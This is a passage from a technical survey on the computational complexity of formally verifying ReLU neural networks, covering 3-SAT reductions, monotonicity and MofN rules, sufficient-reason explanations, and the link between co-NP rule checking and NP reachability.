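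| Layer | Number of nodes | What the nodes compute |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | $4n$ | the two inner ReLU terms for each of the $2n$ literals |
| Second hidden layer | $2n$ | the literal nodes |
| Third hidden layer | $2q$ | the two inner ReLU terms for each clause |
| Fourth hidden layer | $q$ | the clause nodes |
| Output layer | 1 | the sum of the clause nodes minus $q-1$, with ReLU |

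That makes $6n+3q+1$ ReLU nodes in total, or 25 for the formula in the table of examples. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses has more than $10^{30}$ possible assignments, but its network needs only 1,801 nodes. The network has at most $8n+9q$ connections with a non-zero weight, or 4,400 for that formula.

All weights and biases in the network are whole numbers between −3 and 3, except the bias of the output node, which is $-(q-1)$. A weight of 3 occurs only where a clause repeats a literal three times. A computer can write down the network in a few passes over the formula.

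The output node would not need its ReLU if the rule required only that the output be below 1. The output could then be negative, but it could still reach 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

### What the bend in ReLU does

Without ReLU, the rule is easy to check. Every node returns its weighted sum unchanged, so the whole network is one linear function plus a constant, and a linear program can check the rule. Wurm showed in 2024 that several robustness and verification problems are in P for such networks, and Bollig proves the same for the reachability problem. For example, one can find the largest output of a linear network on the unit cube by setting each input separately, to 1 if its overall weight is positive and to 0 if it is negative.

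A linear network can't compute "or". If it returns 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, it must return 2 at $(1,1)$. The clause node needs a bend to keep the value at 1. The output node needs another bend to compute "and", because it must stay at 0 unless every clause is satisfied. Negation needs no bend, since $1-x$ is linear.

Yet a network that can compute "or" and "and" on zeros and ones is not automatically hard to check. Suppose again that the network feeds $x_i$ and $1-x_i$ straight into the clause nodes. To find out whether the output can reach 1, solve

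$$\text{maximise } c_1+\dots+c_q\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_j\le 1,\quad c_j\le \text{(sum of the literals in }C_j),\quad 0\le x_i\le 1.$$

This is an ordinary linear program, even though the clause nodes are nonlinear. Solving it doesn't show whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution, because every formula would appear to have one. At the centre of the cube, every literal is ½, so every clause sum is 1.5 and every clause node is 1.

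The literal nodes make the problem hard because they bend the opposite way from the clause nodes. A clause node rises and then levels off. Its value is the smaller of 1 and the clause sum, so its upper bound can be written as $c_j\le 1$ *and* $c_j\le$ the sum. A literal node is flat and then rises. On the cube its value is the larger of 0 and $2x_i-1$, so its upper bound is $v_i\le 0$ *or* $v_i\le 2x_i-1$. A linear program cannot express "or", so one of the two cases has to be chosen for each variable before the program is run, and $n$ variables have $2^n$ combinations of choices.

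The planes $x_i=½$ cut the unit cube into $2^n$ smaller cubes of side ½, each containing one corner of the unit cube. Inside each small cube, the first hidden layer has a fixed activation pattern. For each variable, either the node with input $2x_i-1$ or the node with input $1-2x_i$ is active. The pattern shows which variables are above ½, so one can read it as a truth assignment. Bends in later layers may cut a small cube into several linear regions, but no linear region overlaps the interiors of two small cubes.

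For this network, the certificate for a false rule therefore contains a solution to the puzzle. The bits for the first hidden layer give the satisfying assignment, and the linear program confirms it. This fits a remark by Sälzer and Lange that guessing is needed for the ReLU nodes and not for the input values. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network computes the constant 0, but it still has at least $2^n$ activation patterns, and a checker that goes through them one by one must confirm that the output is 0 in each.

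Łukasiewicz logic, which allows truth values anywhere between 0 and 1, describes these half-true values exactly. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* defines "not $a$" as $1-a$, "$a$ or $b$" as $\min(1,a+b)$, and "$a$ and $b$" as $\max(0,a+b-1)$. Wurm's clause nodes compute this "or", and the output node computes this "and" for $q$ values at once. The "and" of two statements with truth value ½ is 0, which is how the output node rules out partly true clauses.

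On the unit cube, the literal node $v_i=\max(0,2x_i-1)$ computes the Łukasiewicz truth value of "$x_i$ and $x_i$". Joining a statement to itself with "and" changes nothing in ordinary logic, but in Łukasiewicz logic it lowers every truth value strictly between 0 and 1. On the cube, Wurm's network therefore computes the Łukasiewicz truth value of the original formula with each literal replaced by its conjunction with itself. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows more generally that ReLU networks with whole-number weights implement statements of this logic, and vice versa.

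### Forcing an input to be 0 or 1

Sälzer and Lange deal with fractional inputs differently. Their network lets half-truths through but reports them in separate outputs. It uses $1-x$ for "not", $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b-c)$ for "or", and the plain sum $y$ of the clause values for "and". These work as intended when all inputs are 0 or 1. To recognise such inputs, the network also computes for each variable

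$$z_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(½-x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-½)-½=|x_i-½|-½,$$

which is 0 if $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and non-zero for every other real number. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input gives $y=q$ and $z_i=0$ for every $i$.

For "$x$ and not $x$", the input $x=½$ gives $y=2$, which looks like a solution because the formula has two clauses. But the output specification rejects this input because $z=-½$. In Wurm's network the same input gives 0, so the specification doesn't need to rule it out separately. Written as a rule, Sälzer and Lange's specification becomes "for every input, $y\ne q$ or $z_1\ne 0$ or … or $z_n\ne 0$", which refers to $n+1$ outputs.

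Their gadget replaced a faulty one in *Reluplex*. Katz and colleagues wanted to confine each input to values within a small $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1, and for this they required that

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1+\varepsilon)$$

lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Sälzer and Lange point out that this holds for every $x$ between 0 and 1 when $\varepsilon\le ½$, so the requirement excludes nothing. The error is serious: with every input at ½, all the conditions hold for any formula, and the reduction as printed would declare every formula satisfiable. Katz and colleagues repaired it in a later version, in a slightly different way from Sälzer and Lange.

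In the reachability problem, the input condition cannot replace such gadgets by requiring every input to be 0 or 1, because it is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. Any such list that admits all corners of the cube also admits everything between them. Propositional rules allow "or", so they could express the restriction. They could even contain the entire formula, and then a network with constant output would be enough to prove hardness. Wurm does this for networks with Boolean inputs. The rule about the unit cube contains no "or", so in the main reduction the difficulty comes from the network alone.

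In a second construction, Sälzer and Lange combine the separate outputs into one. They add up the distances $|x_i-½|$ and subtract $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\text{sum of the literals})$ for each clause. On the unit cube, the result is at most $n/2$, and it equals $n/2$ exactly at the satisfying assignments.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* encodes a logical formula as a network with two outputs. The first, $y_1$, is 1 minus the number of false clauses when the inputs are zeros and ones. The second, $y_2$, adds up $x_i-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$, the distance from each input to the nearer of 0 and 1. The paper turns formulas with 5 to 144 variables into 96 test networks. It builds the formulas itself, so the right answer for each network is known in advance.

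Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, put the penalty inside a single output:

$$N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tfrac{1}{n+1}-\sum_i \mathrm{dist}(x_i,\{0,1\})-\sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\text{sum of the literals in }C_j\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathrm{dist}(x_i,\{0,1\})$ is again the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The paper motivates the penalty with a two-variable formula that the input $(½,½)$ appears to satisfy. The printed formula is satisfiable, by $(0,1)$, but adding the clause $(x_1\lor\lnot x_2)$ makes it unsatisfiable, and the example then works.

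| Construction | Inputs considered | The formula is satisfiable exactly when some such input gives | ReLU nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wurm | unit cube | $N=1$ | $6n+3q+1$ |
| Sälzer and Lange, separate outputs | all real inputs | $y=q$ and every $z_i=0$ | $2n+q$ |
| Sälzer and Lange, one output | unit cube | $y=n/2$ | $2n+q$ |
| *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* | unit cube | $y_1=1$ and $y_2=0$ | $2n+q$ |
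| Stargalla and colleagues | all real inputs | $N>0$ | $4n+q+1$ |

Sälzer and Lange's networks also contain nodes that return plain weighted sums, which the table leaves out. Wurm's network is the largest, but its rule needs only one output and a bound that doesn't depend on the formula. The network of Stargalla and colleagues has the same two advantages, but its output never exceeds $1/(n+1)$. For a formula with 100 variables, a checker therefore has to tell 0 from about 0.01, whereas Wurm's output still reaches 1.

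## Are some kinds of rule easier to check than others?

Wurm proved that checking ReLU networks is co-NP-complete for every kind of rule. The rule about the 3-SAT network consists of a box and an upper bound, and checking rules of this form is already co-NP-hard. Richer kinds of rule built from inequalities include this form, so they can't be easier to check. Monotonicity rules don't include it, but they are just as hard. If the network is linear, some kinds of rule become easy to check, while others stay as hard.

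### The kinds of rule

The examples in this table are about the network $N(x_1,x_2)$ that computes the distance between its two inputs.

| Kind | What the rule may contain | Example | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | "and", "or" and "not", joining intervals on single coordinates | If $x_1\ge 3$ and $0\le x_2\le 1$, then $N\ge 2$ | yes |
| Oblique | the same, joining any linear inequalities | If $x_1\ge 2x_2$ and $x_2\ge 1$, then $N\ge 1$ | yes |
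| MofN | a count: at least, exactly or at most $r$ of $t$ listed conditions hold | If at least two of $x_1=0$, $x_2=0$ and $x_1=x_2$ hold, then $N=0$ | yes |
| Total monotonicity | a comparison of the outputs for two inputs | Raising $x_1$, with $x_2$ fixed, never lowers $N$ | no |
| Monotonicity | a comparison of the classes of two inputs | Raising $x_1$, with $x_2$ fixed, never changes the class from "far apart" ($N\ge ½$) to "close" | no |

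The pair $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ refutes both monotonicity rules, since the output falls from 1 to 0.

Wurm uses a matrix $A$ to specify which pairs of inputs a monotonicity rule compares. The total monotonicity rule $(A,i)$ is the statement

$$\text{for all inputs } x, y:\qquad Ax\le Ay\ \Rightarrow\ N(x)_i\le N(y)_i.$$

Each row of $A$ is a linear expression in the inputs, and $Ax\le Ay$ means that no expression is smaller at $y$ than at $x$. To express "raising $x_1$, with $x_2$ fixed", the matrix needs three rows, for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$. The last two keep $x_2$ the same in both inputs. Under the plain monotonicity rule $(A,i)$, if class $i$ wins at $x$ and $Ax\le Ay$, then class $i$ also wins at $y$.

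Without the rows that hold other inputs fixed, the rule would be much stricter. If $A$ had only the row for $x_1$, the rule would compare any two inputs with $x_1\le y_1$, whatever their second coordinates. It would then apply in both directions to two inputs with the same $x_1$, so their outputs would have to be equal, and $N$ could not depend on $x_2$. In general, a total monotonicity rule forces the output to depend on $x$ only through $Ax$.

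Wurm introduced these rules to give a precise meaning to extracted rules that describe inputs and outputs only as "big" or "small". They also matter in practice because, as Wurm notes, regulation requires monotonicity in credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises.

### How the kinds reduce to one another

Every propositional rule is an oblique rule, because an interval on one coordinate is a linear condition. Every oblique rule is an MofN rule that requires exactly one condition to hold from a list of one. A hardness proof for propositional rules and a certificate for MofN rules are therefore enough to establish the complexity of checking all three kinds.

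Wurm leaves open whether adding layers to a network can efficiently turn linear conditions into conditions on single coordinates. For networks that return their raw outputs, a short construction does this if the condition may move into the conclusion. For example, the oblique rule "if $x_1-x_2\ge 2$, then $N\ge 2$" can be replaced by "for every input, $M<2$ or $N\ge 2$", where $M=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ is a second output added to the network. The new rule holds exactly when the old one does, and it uses only intervals on single outputs. The hidden layers have to pass the inputs along to the output layer, which takes two nodes per input in each hidden layer, since $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

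A monotonicity rule concerns two inputs, so it doesn't have the form "if $\varphi(x)$, then $\psi(N(x))$". Wurm gives it that form by putting two copies of the network side by side. The combined network takes $x$ and $y$ as one input and returns both $N(x)$ and $N(y)$. The condition is $Ax\le Ay$, and for total monotonicity the conclusion is $N(x)_i\le N(y)_i$. Both are linear, so this is an oblique rule. For the distance network, the combined network has four inputs and four hidden nodes, and the input $(0,1,1,1)$ is a counterexample because its outputs are 1 and 0.

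For a plain monotonicity rule, the conclusion is "if class $i$ wins at $x$, then it wins at $y$". This means that class $i$ wins at $y$ or that some class beats it at $x$:

$$\big(N(y)_j\le N(y)_i\ \text{ for every } j\big)\quad\lor\quad\big(N(x)_j>N(x)_i\ \text{ for some } j\big).$$

Wurm's paper prints the last inequality as $N(x)_j>N(y)_i$, which must be a misprint, because it compares outputs for two different inputs. The printed formula can be true for a counterexample and false for a pair that is not one. Let $i=1$, and suppose that $N(x)=(3,1)$ and $N(y)=(1,2)$. Class 1 has the larger output at $x$ but not at $y$, so the pair is a counterexample, but the printed formula is true because $3>1$. If instead $N(x)=(1,2)$ and $N(y)=(5,6)$, class 1 has the larger output at neither input, so the pair is not a counterexample, but the printed formula is false. The reduction works if $N(y)_i$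 is replaced with $N(x)_i$.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) takes the same device from software verification, where it is called self-composition and is used to compare two runs of one program. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, also build the input comparison into the network, so that the rule can be checked by verifiers that accept only a box of inputs and a single bound on the output. The combined network takes two numbers $a$ and $b$ for the coordinate in question. A few extra nodes pass the smaller to the first copy and the larger to the second, using $\max(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+b$, and a final node subtracts one copy's output from the other's.

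The printed construction lets the remaining coordinates of the two inputs vary independently, which makes the property too strict. In the example, the output must never rise when $x_1$ rises. The function $-x_1-x_2$ has this property but fails the test, because going from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0)$ leaves $x_1$ unchanged and raises the output from −1 to 0. Feeding the same remaining coordinates to both copies fixes the construction.

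Wurm also reduces total monotonicity to plain monotonicity, by adding one input $a$ that serves as a threshold. The new network returns the pair $(N(x)_i,\,a)$, so its first class wins exactly when $N(x)_i\ge a$. Two new rows in the matrix, for $a$ and $-a$, keep the threshold the same for both inputs. The plain monotonicity rule for the first class then becomes

$$\text{for all } x,y,a:\qquad N(x)_i\ge a\ \text{ and }\ Ax\le Ay\ \Rightarrow\ N(y)_i\ge a.$$

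If the output never falls, this holds for every threshold. Conversely, if it holds for every threshold, it holds for $a=N(x)_i$, which gives $N(y)_i\ge N(x)_i$. For the distance network with threshold ½, the new network returns $(1,½)$ on the first input of the usual counterexample and $(0,½)$ on the second, so the first class wins only on the first input.

### Why monotonicity rules are hard

The reduction to oblique rules shows that checking monotonicity is in co-NP. For hardness, Wurm points out that the 3-SAT network is 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable, but doesn't say which matrix completes the argument. The simplest choice is $A=0$. Then $Ax\le Ay$ becomes $0\le 0$, which is true for every pair of inputs in either order, so the total monotonicity rule requires the network to be constant. If the formula is satisfiable, the network outputs 1 at a satisfying assignment and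 0 at the centre of the cube, where every literal node is 0. The rule therefore holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

The same matrix works for plain monotonicity rules once the network has a second output fixed at ½. If the formula is satisfiable, the network predicts the first class at a satisfying assignment but not at the centre, which violates the rule. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network never predicts the first class, so the rule holds.

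Rules with $A=0$ are not useful for explaining a network, but more natural rules are just as hard to check. For example, if $A$ is the identity matrix, the rule is "raising any of the inputs never lowers the output". Wurm uses this matrix for Boolean networks, and the argument carries over to the 3-SAT network. First test the assignment that makes every variable true. If it satisfies the formula, the formula is satisfiable and there is nothing left to check. Otherwise, the network outputs 0 at $(1,\dots,1)$. Any satisfying assignment then breaks the rule, because raising all its zeros to ones takes the output from 1 to 0. If there is no satisfying assignment, the output is 0 everywhere and the rule applies.

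Even monotonicity in a single coordinate is hard to check. In the 2026 paper, Wurm adds an input $t$ between 0 and 1 to a network that behaves like the 3-SAT network $N$, and forms

$$M(z,t)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(N(z)-t\big).$$

If $N(z)=0$, $M$ stays at 0 as $t$ rises from 0 to 1. If $N(z)=c>0$, $M$ falls from $c$ at $t=0$ to 0 at $t=c$. So $M$ never decreases in $t$ exactly when $N$ is 0 everywhere, that is, when the formula is unsatisfiable. Wurm's construction needs the restriction to $0\le t\le 1$ because $M$ grows without limit as $t$ becomes more negative. Replacing $t$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ removes the restriction, so the result also holds for the 2025 rules, which range over all real inputs.

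### Does the hardness come from the rule or from the network?

Linear networks help to separate the difficulty of the rule from that of the network, because they add none of their own. If the network is linear and the rule joins its inequalities only with "and", a counterexample must satisfy every inequality in the condition and violate at least one in the conclusion. The checker can take the conclusion's inequalities one at a time, reverse each one, and run a linear program to look for a counterexample. A conclusion with $m$ inequalities therefore needs only $m$ linear programs. Wurm used this argument in 2024 to show that the problem is in P.

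Some uses of "or" do no harm. The condition "$x$ is in this box or in that box" splits the rule into two rules, one for each box. The difficulty starts with a long "and" of many "or"s, because multiplying it out can produce exponentially many boxes. Such a condition can contain a whole 3-SAT formula. Take the constant network $N=0$ and the formula $(a\lor b\lor c)\land(\lnot a\lor\lnot b\lor c)$, and form the rule

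$$\big(x_1>½\lor x_2>½\lor x_3>½\big)\land\big(x_1\le ½\lor x_2\le ½\lor x_3>½\big)\ \Rightarrow\ N\ge 1.$$

The conclusion is always false, so the rule holds only if no input meets the condition, which means the formula is unsatisfiable. Here $(1,0,0)$ meets the condition, so the rule fails. Fractional inputs are not a problem here, because every real number is either above ½ or not. The argument doesn't use the network, and the rule is propositional.

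In MofN rules, counting can replace "or". Each variable gets four inequalities, $x_i\le 0$, $x_i\ge 0$, $x_i\le 1$ and $x_i\ge 1$. The numbers 0 and 1 each satisfy three of them, and every other real number satisfies exactly two. Each clause gets one inequality, which states that its literals sum to at least 1, with $1-x_i$ for a negated variable. With $n$ variables and $q$ clauses, there are $4n+q$ inequalities, and at least $3n+q$ of them hold only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. An MofN rule whose condition requires at least $3n+q$ of these inequalities to hold is therefore hard to check, even for a constant network and even though each item it counts is a single linear inequality.

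By contrast, monotonicity rules become easy to check for linear networks. Two copies of a linear network are still linear, so a few linear programs are enough to search for a counterexample. Checking a single coordinate only requires looking at the sign of its overall weight.

| Kind of rule | Linear network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Inequalities joined by "and" | in P | co-NP-complete |
| Arbitrary Boolean combinations | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
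| MofN, counting single inequalities | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Monotonicity and total monotonicity | in P | co-NP-complete |

The first row is the most informative about neural networks, because the rule in that row can't be the source of the hardness. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, checking an upper bound on the output is co-NP-hard on any input region that contains an open set.

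### Networks on zeros and ones

Wurm also considers Boolean networks, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Their nodes apply a step function instead of ReLU, and their weights and biases are −1, 0 or 1. Checking propositional, MofN and total monotonicity rules is co-NP-complete here too, but the proofs are much shorter. The certificate for a false rule is the counterexample, which has one bit per input node, or two if the rule compares a pair of input vectors. Wurm proves hardness for propositional rules by placing a formula in the condition. For total monotonicity, the proof uses the identity matrix and a network that computes the formula, which always exists because Boolean networks can simulate logic circuits. Wurm doesn't define plain monotonicity rules for Boolean networks, since several classes would often tie for the highest output when all outputs are 0 or 1.

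One might expect checking to become easier when there are only finitely many inputs, but for some ReLU networks it becomes harder. A network with three hidden nodes has at most eight activation patterns, so on real inputs eight linear programs can show whether its output is ever positive. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that the same question is NP-hard if the inputs must be 0 or 1. The proof reduces from the partition problem, which asks whether one can split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. One can see why three nodes are enough by letting $s$ be the difference between the two sums, which is a linear function of the inputs if each input assigns one number to a group. The expression

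$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)+\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$$

is 1 at $s=0$ and 0 at every other whole number. On real inputs the expression is useless for this purpose, because setting every input to ½ always gives $s=0$. The extra difficulty comes from the requirement that each input be 0 or 1, which is itself a long "and" of "or"s.

### Sufficient reasons

Research on explaining classifiers has studied one simple kind of propositional rule in detail, the sufficient reason. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input features whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever the other features are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an automated journal editor that rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. The rule's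 condition fixes the values of some features and leaves the others free, and its conclusion names a class.

In the 3-SAT network for the earlier formula $(a\lor b\lor c)\land(\lnot a\lor\lnot b\lor c)$, let the class be "yes" if the output is at least ½. The input $(1,0,1)$ then has class "yes". The third feature is a sufficient reason on its own, because fixing $x_3=1$ satisfies both clauses. Fixing $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ also satisfies both clauses, so the first two features together are another sufficient reason, though neither suffices alone.

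Barceló and colleagues proved that checking a proposed sufficient reason is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks on inputs of 0 and 1. Their hardness proof uses simpler gates than Wurm's, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ for "not", because the inputs can't be fractional. The 3-SAT network gives the same result for real inputs. It classifies the centre of the cube as "no", and the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for that decision exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

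People usually want a short reason. A simple procedure starts with all features and tries to drop them one by one, keeping a feature only if the other remaining features would not suffice. This takes one check per feature, and in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) each check is one query to a neural network verifier. The result depends on the order in which features are tried. For the input $(1,0,1)$, the procedure keeps the first two features if it tries to drop the third first, but keeps only the third if it begins by trying to drop the first.

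Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder. Barceló and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, it is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete to decide whether there is a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for all inputs, …?", and most researchers believe it is strictly larger than both NP and co-NP. There may be exponentially many sets of features to consider, and checking just one is co-NP-complete.

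*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies the same questions for global sufficient reasons. A set of features is a global sufficient reason if any two inputs that agree on those features always have the same class. This amounts to one total monotonicity rule about the classifying network for each class. The matrix has two rows, $x_i$ and $-x_i$, for every feature in the set, which force the two inputs to agree on that feature. If the set is empty, the matrix has no rows and the rules require the class to be constant, as with $A=0$. The corresponding requirement on a network's raw outputs, that they must not depend on secret inputs, is called non-interference in computer security. Wurm proved that checking non-interference is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks even if every input is secret.

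This table gives the complexity of each task when every input is 0 or 1. A perceptron is a network without hidden layers that compares one weighted sum with a threshold.

| Task | Decision trees | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a reason for one decision | in P | in P | co-NP-complete |
| Find the smallest reason for one decision | NP-complete | in P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
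| Check a global reason | in P | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Find the smallest global reason | in P | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |

For ReLU networks, finding the smallest reason is easier globally than for a single decision, which surprised Bassan and colleagues. It is easier because there is only one minimal global reason. If $S$ and $T$ are both global sufficient reasons, and two inputs $x$ and $z$ agree on the features that $S$ and $T$ share, then some third input agrees with $x$ on $S$ and with $z$ on $T$. This input has the same class as $x$, because $S$ is sufficient, and the same class as $z$, because $T$ is. So $x$ and $z$ have the same class, and the shared features are sufficient on their own. Dropping features one by one, in any order, therefore leads to the same smallest set. To show that this set has more than $k$ features, it is enough to list $k+1$ features and,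 for each of them, two inputs that differ only in that feature and have different classes.

The entries for perceptrons depend on restricting the inputs to 0 and 1. If the inputs range over a box of real numbers instead, a single linear program can check a global reason by searching for two inputs that agree on the chosen features, with one weighted sum at or above the threshold and the other below it. Bassan and colleagues state in an appendix that their completeness results for perceptrons also hold for continuous inputs, but this can't be true of checking global reasons over such a box unless P equals NP.

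A global reason is easier to find than a local one, but it often explains less. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that a global reason can leave out a feature only if that feature is strictly redundant, so it often includes nearly all the features. In the three-variable example, the global reason includes all three features, although the third alone is enough to explain the decision at $(1,0,1)$.

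## How does this result relate to the NP-completeness of neural network verification?

Papers on neural networks often state that verification is NP-complete, whereas Wurm proved that rule checking is co-NP-complete. The two results are nearly the same, because the older one is about deciding whether a counterexample exists and Wurm's is about deciding whether there is none.

In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues posed the verification problem as a search. Given a ReLU network, a list of linear inequalities on its inputs and another on its outputs, the problem is to decide whether some input satisfies the first list while its output satisfies the second. This is the reachability problem. In practice, the output inequalities usually describe something the network should never do. For example, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) describes robustness certification as a reachability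 problem in which the input inequalities define a box around a data point and the output inequalities define the region where the decision is wrong.

A rule fails exactly when some input meets its condition while the output breaks its conclusion, so

$$\text{the rule } \varphi\Rightarrow\psi \text{ applies to } N\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\text{no input } x \text{ has } \varphi(x) \text{ true and } \psi(N(x)) \text{ false}.$$

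The right-hand side is true exactly when the answer to a reachability problem is "no". To check the rule "on the unit square, $|x_1-x_2|$ is at most ½", we ask whether any input in the square has an output above ½. The input $(1,0)$ has output 1, so the answer is "yes" and the rule is false. If the bound is 1 instead of ½, the answer is "no" and the rule is true.

Two problems with opposite answers on every instance are complements, and if one is NP-complete, the other is co-NP-complete. If a reduction turns satisfiable formulas into reachability problems with the answer "yes" and unsatisfiable formulas into ones with the answer "no", it also turns satisfiable formulas into false rules and unsatisfiable formulas into true ones, with no change to the network. Any certificate that the bad outputs are reachable also refutes the rule.

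"Verification" can mean deciding whether some input meets an output specification or whether every input does. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines a verification query as a search for an input that produces the bad behaviour, so a solver that returns "unsatisfiable" has confirmed that the behaviour never occurs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez and colleagues) proves that, for very narrow networks, the first problem is NP-complete and the second is co-NP-complete.

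### Turning rules into reachability problems

The match is not quite exact, because rules can contain things that the reachability problem of Katz and colleagues does not allow.

One difference is that the negation of $N\le ½$ is the strict inequality $N>½$, while the reachability problem uses only "at most" and "at least". Wurm (2023), in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, avoided this by putting strict inequalities in the conclusion, so that their negations are not strict. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proved that the search problem stays NP-complete with strict inequalities. The paper compares two classifiers, which requires strict inequalities because the classifiers disagree only if some other output is strictly larger.

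One can also replace the strict inequality $N>½$ directly with $N\ge ½+2^{-p}$, for some $p$ polynomial in the size of the network and the rule. If a rule is false, the largest slack in the linear program for a suitable activation pattern is a positive fraction of polynomial length, so it is at least $2^{-p}$ for a suitable choice of $p$. The replacement therefore doesn't change any answer, and the new bound takes only about $p$ bits to write.

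Rules may also contain "or". Even a simple conclusion such as "$N$ is between 0 and 1" becomes "$N$ is below 0 or above 1" when negated. That gives two reachability problems, and the rule applies if the answer to both is "no". Longer Boolean combinations could give exponentially many problems, but Isac and colleagues proved that one is enough. They reduced any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on inputs and outputs to the question of whether one output can be at least 0.

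One way to do this is to let extra ReLU nodes evaluate the logic, with the larger of two numbers for "or" and the smaller for "and":

$$\max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\qquad \min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

Take the rule "if $x_1\ge 3$ or $x_2\ge 3$, then $N>1$" for the distance network $N=|x_1-x_2|$. A counterexample must have $x_1\ge 3$ or $x_2\ge 3$, and also $N\le 1$. The larger network computes

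$$M(x)=\min\big(\max(x_1-3,\;x_2-3),\;1-N(x)\big),$$

which is at least 0 exactly at the counterexamples. At $(3,3)$ it is $\min(0,1)=0$, so the rule is false. At $(5,0)$ it is $\min(2,-4)=-4$, and that input does obey the rule.

The same construction works for a set of rules. If $M_1,\dots,M_k$ are the networks for $k$ rules, some rule is false exactly when the largest of their outputs is at least 0 for some input. MofN rules don't need a separate construction, because recognising a false MofN rule is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to reachability, which is NP-complete.

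Rules that compare two inputs become reachability problems about two copies of the network side by side. A total monotonicity rule gives one problem, which asks whether inputs with $Ax\le Ay$ can lead to outputs with $N(x)_i>N(y)_i$. A plain monotonicity rule fails if class $i$ has the highest output at $x$ and some other class has a higher output than $i$ at $y$. With $m$ classes, this gives $m-1$ reachability problems, one for each other class.

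Many other properties fit the same pattern:

| Property | It fails exactly when |
|---|---|
| A rule "if $\varphi(x)$ then $\psi(N(x))$" | some $x$ meets $\varphi$ and $N(x)$ breaks $\psi$ |
| Total monotonicity | some $x$ and $y$ have $Ax\le Ay$ and $N(x)_i>N(y)_i$ |
| Robustness of a class at a data point | some $x$ within $\varepsilon$ of the point gets another class |
| Global robustness of the output | some $x$ and $y$ within $\varepsilon$ of each other have outputs more than $\delta$ apart |
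| Equivalence of two networks | some $x$ has $N_1(x)\ne N_2(x)$ |

### From Reluplex to rules

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that reachability is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves of the proof in 2021. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) wanted to confirm that a compressed network behaves like the original. They called two networks $\varepsilon$-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs are always less than $\varepsilon$ apart. They proved that finding a violation is NP-complete and concluded that proving $\varepsilon$-equivalence is co-NP-complete.

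Their hardness proof starts from the problem of Katz and colleagues and compares a network with a second version that also encodes the constraints, so that the two differ by $\varepsilon$ or more only if some input satisfies the constraints. *Revisiting Differential Verification* later pointed out that the proof of membership in NP has the same gap as the proof in *Reluplex*. Activation patterns fill this gap if the difference between outputs is measured by the largest coordinate or by the sum over all coordinates.

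For Euclidean distance, an argument that Wurm used in 2026 for another problem also works here. Once the activation patterns of both networks are fixed, the inputs that produce them form a polyhedron, and the distance between the outputs is a convex function on it. If the polyhedron has a corner, this function either grows without limit in some direction or is largest at a corner. Corners have coordinates of polynomial length.

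In 2023, Wurm extended the reachability result from ReLU to other activation functions by treating a network as a system of constraints on real numbers. For piecewise linear functions with rational coefficients, a known theorem about such systems then determines the complexity. Reachability is in P if, for any two points on the function's graph, all but finitely many points of the line segment between them also lie on the graph. Otherwise it is NP-complete. The graph of ReLU contains $(-1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, but the segment between them lies above the graph except at its endpoints, so reachability is NP-complete. The graph of a linear function is a straight line, so reachability is in P.

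The NP and co-NP results rely on ReLU being piecewise linear. Wurm proved that reachability for any non-linear polynomial activation is complete for the existential theory of the reals, a class that contains NP and most researchers believe is larger. For smooth functions such as the sigmoid, Isac and colleagues showed that whether any algorithm can solve the verification problem depends on Tarski's open question about real arithmetic with exponentials. Rule checking is still the complement of the search problem in these cases, but nobody knows whether every false rule has a short refutation.

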